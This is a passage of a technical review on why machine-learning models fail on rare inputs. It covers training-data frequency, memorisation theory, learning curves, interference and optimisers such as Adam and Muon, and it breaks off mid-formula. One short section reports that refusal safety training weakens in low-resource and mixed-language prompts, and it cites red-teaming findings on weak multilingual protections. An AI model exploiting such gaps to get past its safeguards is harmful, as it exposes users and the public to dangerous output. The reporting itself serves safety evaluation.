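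Across 10 CLIP models, average accuracy rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the count f:

accuracy ≈ a + b log₁₀ f

Each tenfold increase in examples adds the same number of percentage points, b, to a model's score. In an invented example, a model that scores 30% with 100 examples and 40% with 1,000 would need 10,000 to score 50% and 100,000 to score 60%. Ratings of pictures from 24 image-generating models followed the same pattern.

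Models might do better on common concepts only because the training set contains near-copies of the test pictures. To check this, Udandarao and colleagues took a collection of 200 million training examples and removed the 50 million most similar to the test sets. Accuracy fell substantially, but the straight-line pattern remained. The pattern also appeared in models trained on 30 million artificial pictures with a very different mix of concepts, which is harder to explain if it arises only because some concepts are more difficult than others.

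They then collected 130,000 test pictures of 290 of the rarest concepts, about 450 for each. Forty CLIP models scored up to 20 points lower on these than on ImageNet, a standard test of 1,000 classes. Rarity may not explain the whole gap, because some of the concepts, such as the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird, are easy to confuse with related species. The gap was smaller for more capable models, which gained about 1.58 points on the rare concepts for every point they gained on ImageNet.

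The findings of Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) in *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* seem to conflict with this. They found only a weak correlation between a class's frequency and CLIP's accuracy on it. The correlation was weaker than for ordinary classifiers, and it shrank as the training set grew. In one collection of 15 million captioned photographs, 29 ImageNet classes each appear fewer than ten times. A CLIP model trained on that collection was right at least half the time on 12 of those classes.

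Much of the conflict comes from averaging. Udandarao and colleagues plot the average accuracy of all the concepts in each bin, which hides the differences between individual concepts. In a similar plot by Wen and colleagues, accuracy was also lower on average for the tail classes, but it varied widely among them. Frequency therefore predicts the average accuracy over many rare concepts fairly well, but it doesn't reliably predict the accuracy on any one of them.

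For combinations of common things, the evidence is mixed. Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, selected test photographs whose objects had never all occurred together in training. CLIP found the photograph matching a caption about as reliably for these new combinations as for familiar ones. Its success depended on the geometric mean of the objects' separate frequencies:

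(f₁ × f₂ × … × fₙ)^(1/n)

If one object has a million examples and another has a hundred, their geometric mean is only 10,000, so the rarer object keeps the pair's mean low. This study shares some authors with the one by Udandarao and colleagues, so it is not an independent replication.

*Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) tested CLIP on artificial pictures that showed an ImageNet object together with something else. Accuracy rose with how much more often the two concepts occurred together in training than their separate frequencies would predict (r = 0.99). The accuracy gap between pairs at the high and low ends of this measure was 18%.

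The tasks differ, which may explain some of the disagreement. A model may be able to find a matching photograph by recognising only some of its objects, but to name one object it has to ignore the misleading objects around it. Neither test covers cases like Koopman's example of a stop sign held by a construction worker, where the meaning depends on who is holding what. Wiedemer and colleagues expect such cases to be less predictable.

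### Languages with little training text

Almost every input is rare in a language that makes up a tiny share of the training text. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, cites emerging evidence that safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, can degrade when people write in languages other than English. The problem is worst in languages with little training text and in prompts that mix languages.

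Official testing has found similar problems. In Singapore's 2026 red-teaming challenge, participants from 14 countries in Asia and the Pacific looked for data leaks in AI applications, using English and regional languages. They found inconsistent security behaviour and inadequate multilingual protections, according to a summary published with Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*.

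One possible explanation is that a model learns to understand a language and to refuse requests in it from different data. It may have enough text in a language to usefully answer a harmful request, but too few examples of refusals. But languages also differ in script and in how well the test prompts were translated, so comparing them cannot show how much of the weakness is due to scarce training data.

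### Whether low frequency causes the failures

Rare inputs may also be harder, have worse labels, or come from worse documents. Any of these could make accuracy fall with frequency even if frequency itself had no effect.

Labels are the easiest to check. If 10% of the labels in the rarest bin are wrong, a perfect system will score only about 90% there, so label errors concentrated in the tail make the trend look steeper than it is. Wen and colleagues point out that ImageNet has separate classes called "sunglass" and "sunglasses", and no amount of data will resolve that overlap. Random errors in the counts tend to make the trend look flatter than it is. Udandarao and colleagues found that in 5% to 36% of training pairs, depending on the data set, the picture and the caption had no concept in common.

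Kandpal and colleagues tested whether questions about rare facts were harder by looking at how well people did on the same questions. People who could read the relevant Wikipedia text were most accurate on questions with few relevant training documents. Language models that received the right passage showed the same pattern. So the rare questions were not harder to answer from a text, and the models had trouble recalling the facts.

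The strongest evidence comes from changing the frequency and retraining. Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters, then sampled 100 trivia questions from each bin, deleted every relevant document from the training data and trained a second model. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents but barely changed on those with few, because the first model had already done badly on them.

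The comparison has two weaknesses. The deletions cut the second model's training text by about 30%, which made it slightly worse overall. Each bin also has 100 questions, so each accuracy has a margin of error of up to about 10 points. Neither weakness seems likely to explain a large drop, but the experiment gives only a rough idea of how accuracy depends on the count.

Wen and colleagues cut the tail classes in a set of captioned pictures to one example each, or to none. CLIP models trained from scratch on this set failed on those classes. Models that started with a text component from an earlier CLIP model did much better, because that component had already learned about the classes from other data. Rarity in one training set therefore hurts performance less if part of the system was trained on the same concept elsewhere.

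| Study | What it counts | Does it change the frequency? |
|---|---|---|
| Kandpal and colleagues | Documents that mention both question and answer | Yes, by deleting them |
| Wen and colleagues | Pictures in each class | Yes, by cutting classes to one or none |
| Mallen and colleagues | Wikipedia page views | No |
| Algayres and colleagues | Occurrences of a word | No |
| Udandarao and colleagues | Picture–caption pairs with a concept | No |
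| Wiedemer and colleagues | The same, for each object in a combination | No |
| *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* | How often concepts occur together | No |

Inserting the same kind of material at different frequencies can separate the effect of the number of documents from the effect of their quality. Deleting documents can't do this because it removes the good ones along with the bad. In the insertion experiment by Huang and colleagues, the smaller models missed the tasks that were both rare and complex. Low frequency can therefore cause failure by itself, but in any particular frequency bin the cause may still be bad labels or hard items. Rechecking the labels and asking people to attempt the items is cheaper than collecting more data, so a team should do that first.

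## How many examples a rare case needs

A learner may need no examples of a rare kind of input, or many thousands. The number depends on how much the rare kind has in common with frequent kinds, and on whether training on the frequent kinds disrupts what the learner has learned about the rare one. The easiest case to analyse is a kind that shares nothing with the others but can be learned from one example.

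### Why a learner should fit examples that look useless

Feldman proved his theorem on memorisation for a model in which the inputs fall into N subpopulations, each with one correct label. Each subpopulation gets a frequency at random from a fixed list, and the frequencies are then rescaled to add up to 1. The learner isn't given the subpopulations' frequencies, and it often cannot infer a subpopulation's label from the rest of the data.

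He defines how much a learner memorises example i as a difference between two probabilities:

mem(i) = Pr[correct on example i after training on all the data] − Pr[correct on example i after training on all the data except example i]

The probabilities are over the random choices made in training, such as the starting values of the parameters. If a classifier labels a photograph correctly in 95% of the training runs that include it and in 15% of those that leave it out, the photograph's memorisation value is the difference, 0.80. A typical photograph has a value near zero, because the classifier can learn to label it correctly from similar photographs.

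For singletons, the theorem gives

expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ × expected number of singletons the learner gets wrong

where n is the number of training examples, α is the frequency of a subpopulation, and

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

The chance that a subpopulation with frequency α appears exactly once in n examples is proportional to α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹. So τ₁, the average of the frequencies weighted by that chance, is the expected frequency of a subpopulation that has appeared once. A learner that gets the singleton wrong also gets the rest of its subpopulation wrong, which lowers its accuracy by τ₁ on average.

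Some singletons are worth much less than τ₁, but the learner can't tell which. Feldman gives an example with two levels of frequency. With 10,000 training examples, half of all inputs come from 5,000 kinds with a frequency of one in 10,000 each, and the other half from 50 million kinds with a frequency of one in 100 million each. The training set will contain about 1,840 singletons from the 5,000 more frequent kinds and about 5,000 from the 50 million rarer kinds.

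Fitting a singleton whose kind has frequency 1/n, here one in 10,000, improves predictions on one in 10,000 future inputs. Fitting an extremely rare one gains practically nothing, because its kind will almost never recur. A learner can't use counts to tell the two apart, because all 6,840 singletons have a count of one. If it ignored them all, it would avoid memorising 5,000 useless labels but would have to guess on an extra 18% of future inputs. The best policy is to fit them all, since doing so has no downside in this model.

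In the earlier Zipf example of 50,000 samples and 50,000 kinds, τ₁ is about 0.47/n. The least frequent kind has a frequency of 0.09/n, so a kind that appears once in the data set is, on average, about five times as frequent as the rarest kind. About 17% of the samples are singletons. With ten equally common classes, a learner that guesses the singletons' labels gets nine in ten wrong, which adds 0.17 × 0.9 × 0.47, or about 7 percentage points, to its error. The lowest achievable error is about 15%, since any learner has to guess on kinds that the data set lacks. With two equally common classes, guessing on the singletons adds 4 points to a minimum of 8.5%.

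If every kind's frequency is either far above or far below 1/n, nearly all the singletons are useless and τ₁ is tiny, so the penalty nearly vanishes.

Wrong labels weaken the argument but don't overturn it. If a singleton's given label is more likely to be correct than any other label, by some margin κ, the penalty for not fitting it is multiplied by κ. The learner should still fit it, and will therefore memorise some mistakes. It doesn't need to memorise the wrong label of an example with many correctly labelled neighbours, because it can infer the right label from them.

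The theorem assumes that fitting one example also changes the predictions on the rest of its subpopulation, which Feldman calls coupling. This is plausible for methods that copy the label of the nearest training example, and he proves it for certain linear classifiers. He argues that it extends to deep networks because they resemble both. The theorem also counts all errors equally, so it understates the value of a singleton when failures on that rare kind do great harm.

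### Testing the theory on photographs

Measuring memorisation directly would require removing each example in turn and retraining the network many times. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, used a method that needs less computation. They trained 2,000 networks on ImageNet, each on a random 70% of the training images. For every image, they then compared the networks that had trained on it with those that had not.

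About 32% of the images had a memorisation value of 0.3 or more. Many of these were unusual views of their class, and others were ambiguous or mislabelled. Removing the whole 32% lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, while removing the same number of random images lowered it by about 2.6. The difference is modest, but it suggests that many of the memorised images were useful, since removing mostly useless images should have lowered accuracy less than removing random ones.

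The theory also predicts that a memorised example should help with a few similar test inputs and hardly any others. Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs in which a memorised training image raised accuracy on a test image of the same class by at least 15 percentage points. They found 1,641 such pairs in ImageNet, involving 1,462 test images, or 2.9% of the test set. For 1,298 of these test images, only one training image had an effect this large.

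In CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, they found 1,015 pairs, which involved 8.9% of the test set. They removed the training images in these pairs, at most 1,015 of 50,000, and retrained the network 100 times. Overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.5%. Accuracy on the paired test images, which resembled the removed training images, fell from 72.1% to 45.4%. That drop accounts for 2.38 of the 2.54 points lost overall. This is strong evidence for the theory, at least for image classifiers of that period.

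Some of the benefit of memorisation comes from flaws in the data sets. When a training image raised accuracy on a test image by more than 40 points, the two were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same session. In most pairs the effect was smaller, and the images looked alike but usually came from different sessions. A system in use will receive fewer near-copies of its training data, so memorisation may help it less than it did in these tests.

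### The learning curve when one example is enough

A learning curve shows how error falls as the training set grows. *Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021) analyses a learner that stores every example and recalls the label when the same kind appears again. This learner fails only on kinds absent from its training set, so its expected error is the missing mass, which Good–Turing estimates.

Under Zipf's law with β above 1, the curve takes four steps to derive. After n examples, the learner has probably met most kinds with a frequency above about 1/n. Because frequency falls as i to the power of −β, it reaches 1/n at a rank k of about n^(1/β). The kinds beyond rank k have a total frequency of about k^(−(β−1)). Substituting for k gives

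error ∝ n^(−(β−1)/β)

At β = 2, the error falls as n^(−1/2), so halving it takes four times the data. At β = 1.25, it falls as n^(−1/5), so halving it takes 32 times the data. Hutter's simulations at β = 2 and β = 1.1 gave exponents close to the predicted ones.

A heavy tail can therefore make progress slow even for a learner that needs only one example of each kind. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) derives the same result and contrasts it with the case of K equally frequent kinds, where the error falls much faster, as e^(−n/K), with the number of examples n.

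The formula does not apply when β is 1 or less, because the frequencies of infinitely many kinds would then add up to more than 1. With a finite number of kinds, the error eventually falls faster than any power law, once the learner has been trained on most of the rarest kinds. Hutter found this faster fall with the word frequencies of a book.

If each kind needs 100 examples instead of one, the learner needs roughly 100 times as much data to reach the same error, but the exponent stays the same. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) uses a similar threshold for data built up from rules, where the learner acquires a rule once its frequency exceeds a constant divided by the number of examples.

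### When common inputs drown out rare ones

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, argue that the rarer a kind of input is, the more examples of it a network needs. They reason that common situations often have several acceptable answers. A driver approaching a slow lorry could overtake or stay behind, but the recording shows only one choice. The labels of common inputs are therefore partly random, and this randomness disturbs the parameters that the network needs for rare inputs.

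In one model, 90% of inputs are of a single common type, whose label is effectively a coin toss. The other 10% are divided among many rare kinds, whose frequencies follow Zipf's law and whose labels are fixed. A network with one hidden layer trains by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), adjusting its parameters after every example. For a rare kind with frequency p, the analysis tracks the one direction in the network's parameters that encodes that kind's label.

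Each example of the rare kind pushes the network the same way along this direction. After T training examples, the pushes add up to a signal proportional to pT. The common examples push it too. Even a network that correctly predicts a 50% chance of each label gets an update, because the training example shows only one of the two. Along the direction that matters for the rare kind, each of these updates has a size of about 1/√d, where d is the number of input dimensions, and a random sign. Random steps mostly cancel, so T of them add up to about √T times the size of one step, or √(T/d). The signal-to-noise ratio is

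pT / √(T/d) = p√(Td)

The network learns the rare kind reliably only when this ratio is at least about 1, which requires

T ≥ 1/(dp²)

Halving p therefore quadruples the data needed to learn a kind, but only doubles the data needed to see one example of it. After T examples, the network has learned the kinds more frequent than about 1/√(dT). Using this cut-off instead of 1/n in the earlier derivation gives an error proportional to T^(−(β−1)/(2β)), with half the earlier exponent.

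| β | Exponent if one example is enough | Data needed to halve the error | Exponent with noisy updates | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 4 times | 1/4 | 16 times |
| 1.5 | 1/3 | 8 times | 1/6 | 64 times |
| 1.25 | 1/5 | 32 times | 1/10 | 1,024 times |
| 1.1 | 1/11 | 2,048 times | 1/22 | about 4 million times |

If the noise argument holds for real driving systems, collecting more of the same data is close to hopeless for the far tail.

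### Whether the noise argument holds in practice

The noise raises the data requirement only for kinds rarer than about 1/d, because 1/(dp²) is larger than 1/p only when p is below 1/d. If d is 1,000, a kind that makes up one input in 1,000 needs about 1,000 inputs by either formula. A kind that makes up one input in a million should appear after about a million inputs, but the network would need about a billion inputs, including 1,000 examples of the kind, to overcome the noise. The table's last two columns therefore apply only once the remaining errors come from kinds much rarer than 1/d.

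The noise also has to reach the parameters used for the rare kind. In Hutter's model it never does, because the learner stores each kind separately. He finds that noisy labels add a separate error but don't change the Zipf exponent. The disagreement is therefore about whether common and rare inputs update the same parameters throughout training.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's argument assumes that the random pushes from common inputs continue at full size for all T steps, which is doubtful even in their own network. Their appendix describes a set of parameters that solves the task, in which the hidden units for rare kinds are switched off whenever a common input arrives. These are ReLU units, which get no update when switched off, so the pushes should die away as the network approaches this solution. The argument may still describe early training well, or networks whose units respond to common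 and rare inputs alike. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua report no experiment that would settle this, and their suggestion that deeper networks do even worse is a conjecture.

One way to test the argument is to compare kinds that occur the same number of times in training sets of different sizes. If the noise matters, the network should do worse on the kind in the larger set, because it makes up a smaller share of the examples. The LongTail-Swap results are mixed. The larger corpus generally improved performance on words that occurred the same number of times, which is evidence against the argument. The whole-word model's drop to chance on words seen once is consistent with the argument, but limited model capacity could also explain it.

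Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also appeal to measurements from language models. They attribute an exponent below 0.1 for the amount of data to the "Chinchilla law", and calculate that a hundredfold reduction in error would take 10²⁰ times as much data. That exponent comes from an older law, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), where Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI fitted a value of about 0.095. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who introduced the Chinchilla model in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), fitted about 0.28, after subtracting a constant for the loss that no model can remove. With their exponent, a hundredfold reduction takes about 14 million times as much data. Both laws describe the loss in predicting text, not errors in driving.

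A small exponent would not confirm the noise argument. It implies an exponent of 0.1 when β = 1.25, but the one-example curve has the same exponent when β = 1.11. Estimates of β are rarely good enough to tell these two values apart.

The essay comes from Mobileye and ends by referring readers to the company's own workaround. Anyone can check the algebra, but the claim that real driving systems behave like this one-layer network still needs independent evidence.

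### Features shared with common inputs

Real rare inputs usually share features with common ones, unlike the rare kinds discussed so far, which had nothing in common with each other. Shared features can greatly reduce the number of examples a system needs to learn a rare case. *Long-Tailed Learning Requires Feature Learning* (Laurent, von Brecht and Bresson, 2022) studies this with artificial sentences. Each word belongs to a hidden concept, such as dairy, vegetable or meat, and a sentence's category depends on its sequence of concepts.

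Suppose the training set has only one sentence from a rare sequence, "cheese, butter, lettuce, chicken, leek", and the test sentence is "butter, yogurt, carrot, beef, lettuce". Comparing them word by word doesn't help, because the words differ in every position. But both sentences follow the same sequence of concepts: dairy, dairy, vegetable, meat, vegetable. A learner that has worked out from common sentences which words are interchangeable can match the two.

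The main experiment used 150 words, five concepts and 1,000 categories. Each category had five training sentences from a common sequence and one from a rare sequence. Laurent and colleagues prove that if someone fixes the features before seeing the task, a classifier that copies the label of the most similar training sentence will fail on more than 98.4% of new sentences from the rare sequences, averaged over all possible tasks. A small neural network that learned its own features got 99.8% of them right.

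Extra examples made little difference without good features. With the best fixed features for this kind of task, increasing the training sentences from each rare sequence from one to five raised the success rate only from 0.7% to 2.2%. One example was enough for the neural network because it had already learned nearly everything else from the common sentences.

The artificial task is unusually favourable to sharing because the rare sentences use the same words and concepts as the common ones, and the network processes every word in the same way. A rare object with a shape or material that never occurs in common inputs would benefit much less. Still, the gain that Wen and colleagues got from a text component trained on other data also suggests that rare cases can benefit from what a system learns elsewhere.

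### Recombining memorised parts

Some rare inputs are new combinations of parts that the learner has already seen. Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025) show in *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* that memorising a part once can be enough to handle it in new combinations. In their theory, the correct output is a weighted sum of the features present in the input. If a training example contains one rare feature and several common ones, the learner can find the rare feature's contribution by subtracting the known contributions of the common features from the output.

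When the labels have no noise, this works for almost all the features in the training data, because few examples contain more than one rare feature. If the feature frequencies follow a power law with exponent β, the bound on the test error falls as n^(−(1−1/β)), up to logarithmic factors. The one-example curve has the same exponent, but this bound also covers inputs that combine several rare features never seen together. With noisy labels, the error on a feature seen once stays near the noise level.

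Zhou and colleagues tested the idea on neural networks that added three handwritten digits. In the 32,000 training examples, 0 appeared 77,435 times and 8 appeared 955 times, and the team varied the number of 9s. Every test example contained a 9, and most were combinations of digits absent from the training set. Networks that processed each digit separately before combining the results did well, while a network that mixed the three images from its first layer did much worse.

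They then added ten characters from Omniglot, a collection of handwritten alphabets, each with a value from 0 to 9. Each character appeared in only one training example, and each test example contained two of them. The networks that processed images separately had test losses between 0.14 and 0.18, while the network that mixed the images had a loss of 23. When they added a strong penalty on large parameters, which stopped the networks from fully memorising the training set, the losses of the networks that processed images separately rose to between 0.6 and 2.9.

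The test used the same Omniglot images as the training set, so it shows that a network can recombine memorised images but not that it can recognise a new drawing of a character it has seen once. Addition is also an easy way to combine parts, because a 9 adds the same amount whatever is next to it, whereas in Koopman's example the construction worker changes what the stop sign means. Zhou and colleagues add that memorisation can be harmful when a rare feature happens to occur alongside an unrelated one or has the wrong label.

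### Learning from examples in the input

Some models can also learn a rare kind of case after training, by using examples in their current input, such as a few labelled cases at the start of a prompt. This is called in-context learning, and it doesn't change the model's parameters. The training set may then need no examples of that kind.

Heavy-tailed data can help produce in-context learning, the ability to learn from examples in the input. Chan and colleagues (2022) found in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* that this ability emerges when the training data contain many rare classes and are bursty, meaning that items appear in clusters. A rare surname, for instance, may be absent from thousands of articles and then appear ten times in one. In such data, the earlier part of an input is often a better guide to a rare item than anything the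 model could have stored about it. They also found that the ability was stronger when the same item could have different meanings in different places.

A model that relied only on its context would be poor at common things, which are easier to store in the parameters. Chan and colleagues found that a model could learn from context and also store common things in its parameters when the class frequencies followed a skewed Zipf distribution. But only transformers, the type of network behind today's large language models, developed in-context learning from such data; recurrent networks, an older type that reads its input one step at a time, did not. *Eliciting In-Context Learning in Vision-Language Models for Videos* (2023) later used the same properties to choose training data for models that process video.

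In-context learning still needs someone to notice the rare case and supply suitable examples. A radiologist who suspects an unusual tumour may have time to find a few labelled scans to give the model, but a self-driving car that comes upon a fallen motorcyclist has to rely on what it learned in training.

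## Finding what in training makes a model fail on rare inputs

A model can fail on a rare kind of input even when its training set has hundreds of examples of that kind. Collecting more examples may then waste money, because the cause could be the model's size, how training adjusts its parameters, or what engineers did to the model after training.

The easiest check is to measure how often the finished model is wrong on the rare examples it trained on. If this training error is high, training never fitted those examples, perhaps because the model is too small or learned them too slowly. If it is low but the model still fails on new inputs of the same kind, the model has probably memorised the examples or relies on a feature that holds only in common cases. The error on rare examples has to be measured separately because it barely affects the average training error.

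### Capacity and interference

In the linear set-up of Huang and colleagues, a network too small for all its tasks performs best when it keeps the features with the highest utility. A feature's utility is the frequency of its task multiplied by the feature's strength, which is how much of that task's error it removes.

Suppose a common task makes up 95% of the data and a rare task makes up 5%. Each task has features with strengths of 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on.

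| Rank | Feature | Frequency × strength | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Common task, first | 0.95 × 1 | 0.950 |
| 2 | Common task, second | 0.95 × 1/4 | 0.238 |
| 3 | Common task, third | 0.95 × 1/9 | 0.106 |
| 4 | Common task, fourth | 0.95 × 1/16 | 0.059 |
| 5 | Rare task, first | 0.05 × 1 | 0.050 |
| 6 | Common task, fifth | 0.95 × 1/25 | 0.038 |

A network with room for four features learns nothing about the rare task. It still removes 82% of the average error, so the failure is hard to see in its overall loss. A network with room for five would remove 61% of the rare task's error. The rare task's second feature ranks tenth, so a network would need room for ten to learn it too.

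Changing the data can have the same effect as enlarging the network. If the rare task made up 6% of the data instead of 5%, its first feature would have a utility of 0.060, just above the 0.059 of the common task's fourth feature. The network with room for four features would then learn the rare task's first feature instead of the common task's fourth. Huang and colleagues suggest that raising a task's frequency may be more efficient than training a larger model.

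The ranking describes where training ends up. Along the way, a small network does learn something from each rare example, but it loses this before the next one arrives. Huang and colleagues illustrate the process with a single unit that can point towards the common task's feature or the rare task's feature. Suppose a rare example turns the unit slightly towards the rare feature, and G common examples follow. With a learning rate of η (the size of each training step), the part of the turn that remains is about

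e^(−2ηG)

If η is 0.01, 37% of the turn remains after 50 common examples and 2% after 200. A unit that gets one rare example in every 200 therefore starts almost from scratch each time. When updates for some kinds of input undo what the network learned from another kind, this is called interference.

A wider network forgets less of what it learns from rare examples because the remaining error on a task limits how much that task's examples change the network. Huang and colleagues prove that the combined update from the common tasks is at most a constant times the square root of their remaining error. Once the network has learned the common tasks well, their updates are too weak to erase much of what it learned from the last rare example.

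To test this, the team withheld the rare task for up to 1,280 training steps at a time and then supplied all the missing examples in one batch, which left the task's overall frequency unchanged. Narrow networks learned part of the task from each batch and lost nearly all of it before the next, while wide networks retained enough to improve from one batch to the next.

### Rare tasks in language models

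For their insertion experiment, Huang and colleagues trained OLMo models, an open family of language models, in five sizes on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text. To make the two inserted tasks, they picked 100 tokens at random and assigned each a hidden number from 0 to 99. In the comparison task, two of these tokens appear together, and a third token shows whether the first has the smaller number. In the addition task, the third token is the one whose number is the sum of the first two tokens' numbers, starting again from 0 after 99.

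Each task has 10,000 possible examples. The models trained on half of them and were tested on the other half to see whether they had worked out the hidden numbers or only memorised examples. Task frequencies ranged from about a thousand examples per batch to one every ten batches, where a batch is the text the model processes between updates.

How far the smaller models fell behind depended on how often the task appeared in training. When the comparison task appeared 10 to 100 times per batch, models of all sizes were about equally good at it at any given level of general language ability, so the smaller models were only slower. At one example per batch, the smaller models stopped improving on the task, one size after another, while the larger ones continued to improve. On the addition task, only the larger models trained at the higher frequencies could solve new examples.

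The spacing of the examples mattered too. The models did worse with 100 examples in every hundredth batch than with one example in every batch. The total number of examples was the same, so a shortage of data doesn't easily explain the difference.

The team also looked for interference inside the models. They estimated the direction in which the comparison task should change a set of important units, and compared it with the direction in which ordinary text changed them. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are unrelated. In the 20-million-parameter model, the similarity averaged 0.10 but varied widely from batch to batch (±0.09), so ordinary text kept disturbing the units that the task needed. In the billion-parameter model, it averaged practically zero and varied by ±0.02.

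These experiments are good evidence that capacity and interference can cause failures on rare tasks. But they cover two artificial tasks, and the largest model had 4 billion parameters. Huang and colleagues did not test larger models or models trained on far more data for their size. Their theory implies that a larger model learns more of the tail but still doesn't learn whatever has the lowest utility.

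To test whether a model is too small to learn the rare examples, the team can retrain a wider model on the same data. If the wider model does better on those examples, capacity is a possible cause, but larger models also tend to need fewer examples. The team can distinguish between these explanations by training the smaller model for longer. If its error on the rare examples has levelled off, more training won't fix it. To check for interference, the team can measure this error just after a batch that contains rare examples and again just before the next such batch. A rise between the two measurements suggests that training on the batches in between is undoing what the model learned.

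### Slow optimisers

An optimiser is the rule that turns the loss into changes to the parameters. Plain gradient descent changes each parameter in proportion to how strongly it affects the average loss. A rare class contributes little to the average, so the parameters that matter only to that class change slowly.

Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* with a model that has one parameter per class. If class k has frequency πₖ and the step size is α, the share of the original error in its parameter that remains after t steps is

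(1 − απₖ)ᵗ

A larger α would speed up learning on the rare classes, but training becomes unstable if α is much above 1 divided by the frequency of the most common class. Suppose the most common word makes up 7% of a text, as "the" does in the Brown Corpus, and a rare word appears once per million words. At the largest safe α, the error for the common word disappears in one step, while the error for the rare word takes about 49,000 steps to halve.

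Sign descent avoids the problem by using only the sign of each parameter's gradient, so every parameter moves the same distance. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, behaves similarly because it divides each parameter's update by a running estimate of the size of its recent gradients.

Kunstner and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 language model with SGD and with Adam, and sorted the words by frequency into ten groups, each covering about a tenth of the text. SGD made little or no progress on the low-frequency groups, while Adam made progress on all ten.

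To check that the cause was frequency and not something peculiar to language, the researchers altered MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Half of the new data set held the ten original classes, with about 5,000 images each. The other half held about 10,000 new classes with five images each, made by adding a barcode to the corner of existing images. Both gradient descent and Adam had reduced the loss to zero on the unaltered MNIST. On the new data set, Adam made progress on both halves, while gradient descent made almost no progress on the rare classes.

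Gradient descent was slow on rare classes even when every update used the whole training set, so random sampling can't be the cause. This differs from the problem Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua describe, in which random updates from common inputs overwhelm those from rare inputs. Giving rare classes more weight in the loss also helped SGD, as expected if their low weight was the problem.

Kunstner and colleagues analyse a simple case in which each class has a single input and the inputs have nothing in common. They prove that under gradient descent, the loss on class k after training time t is proportional to 1/(πₖt), where πₖ is the class's frequency. A class half as frequent therefore takes twice as long to reach the same loss. Under sign descent, the loss falls exponentially, at the same rate whatever the class's frequency. This case favours sign descent because each input lines up with its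 own set of parameters. Kunstner and colleagues mostly measured training loss, although the GPT-2 model showed a similar pattern on new text.

### Muon and rare associations

Muon is a newer optimiser that works on whole matrices of parameters. Any update to a matrix is a sum of separate directions, each with its own size:

update = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Muon sets all the sizes s₁, s₂, … to 1. If a common fact produces an update of size 0.95 in one direction and a rare fact produces one of size 0.05 in another, gradient descent moves 19 times as far for the common fact, while Muon moves equally far for both.

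Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* by using three optimizers, SGD, Adam and Muon, to train a 160-million-parameter model to answer questions about more than 200,000 invented people. The number of times each person appeared in the training data followed a power law. All three optimizers gave nearly perfect accuracy on the people who appeared most often. On the rare ones, accuracy was poor with SGD, better with Adam, and substantially better still with Muon.

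They also trained models on ordinary web text and applied Muon to only some of the matrices. Using it for the feed-forward layers and the attention value and output matrices gave about 95% of the full improvement over Adam. Earlier research had identified these as the parts of a language model that store facts. Using Muon only for the attention query and key matrices, which control which parts of the text the model draws on, gave about 9%.

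Muon's advantage may be mostly speed. In *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization*, Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2025) trained image classifiers on data in which some classes had 20 times as many examples as others. Muon did better on the small classes, particularly early in training. For a simplified linear model, they prove that gradient descent and a simplified version of Muon eventually reach the same solution. But a language model may pass over its text only once, so training can end before it learns a rare fact.

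Muon's benefit also depends on the rest of the training method. *Muon in Vision Transformers* (2026) tested Muon on Pl@ntNet-300K, a long-tailed collection of plant photographs. Class-balanced accuracy was 37.7% with a full set of techniques that blend and alter the training images, but 31.5% without the blending and random alterations.

All these experiments used countable rare classes or facts. *On the Comparison of Optimizers for Imbalanced Learning* (Lezane, Bachoc and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on groups hidden inside a class. It analyses an early phase of training in which the loss on the majority falls regardless of what the hidden minority looks like. As the minority gets smaller, this phase lengthens much more under gradient descent than under simplified versions of Adam and Muon. In experiments on text, tables and images, Adam and Muon both learned minority groups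 better than SGD, but which of the two was better depended on the problem.

An engineer who suspects the optimiser is causing the failures can plot the loss on the rare examples during training. If that loss is still falling when training stops, longer training or a different optimiser may help. A comparison between optimisers is fair only if the engineer tunes the step size for each. A better optimiser can't make up for a lack of capacity, though. Huang and colleagues trained their narrow networks with a version of Adam, and those networks still did not learn the rare tasks.

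### Collapsed representations

A classifier's last layer has one direction for each class and picks the class whose direction best matches the input's features. When the classes are equally common and training runs long enough, the directions tend to spread out as widely and evenly as possible. With four classes, each direction ends up about 109 degrees from every other.

In *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model* (2021), Fang, He and colleagues studied what happens when some classes are much rarer than others. To make the mathematics manageable, they analyzed a simplified network that treats the features entering the last layer as free variables. They predicted that the last layer's directions for different rare classes can merge, which they call minority collapse. A network in this state can distinguish rare classes from common ones but cannot tell the rare classes apart.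 They then confirmed the prediction in experiments on real networks.

A formula from Kunstner and colleagues suggests how the merging might begin. In a linear classifier with c classes that starts from zero, the first update to the direction for class k is proportional to

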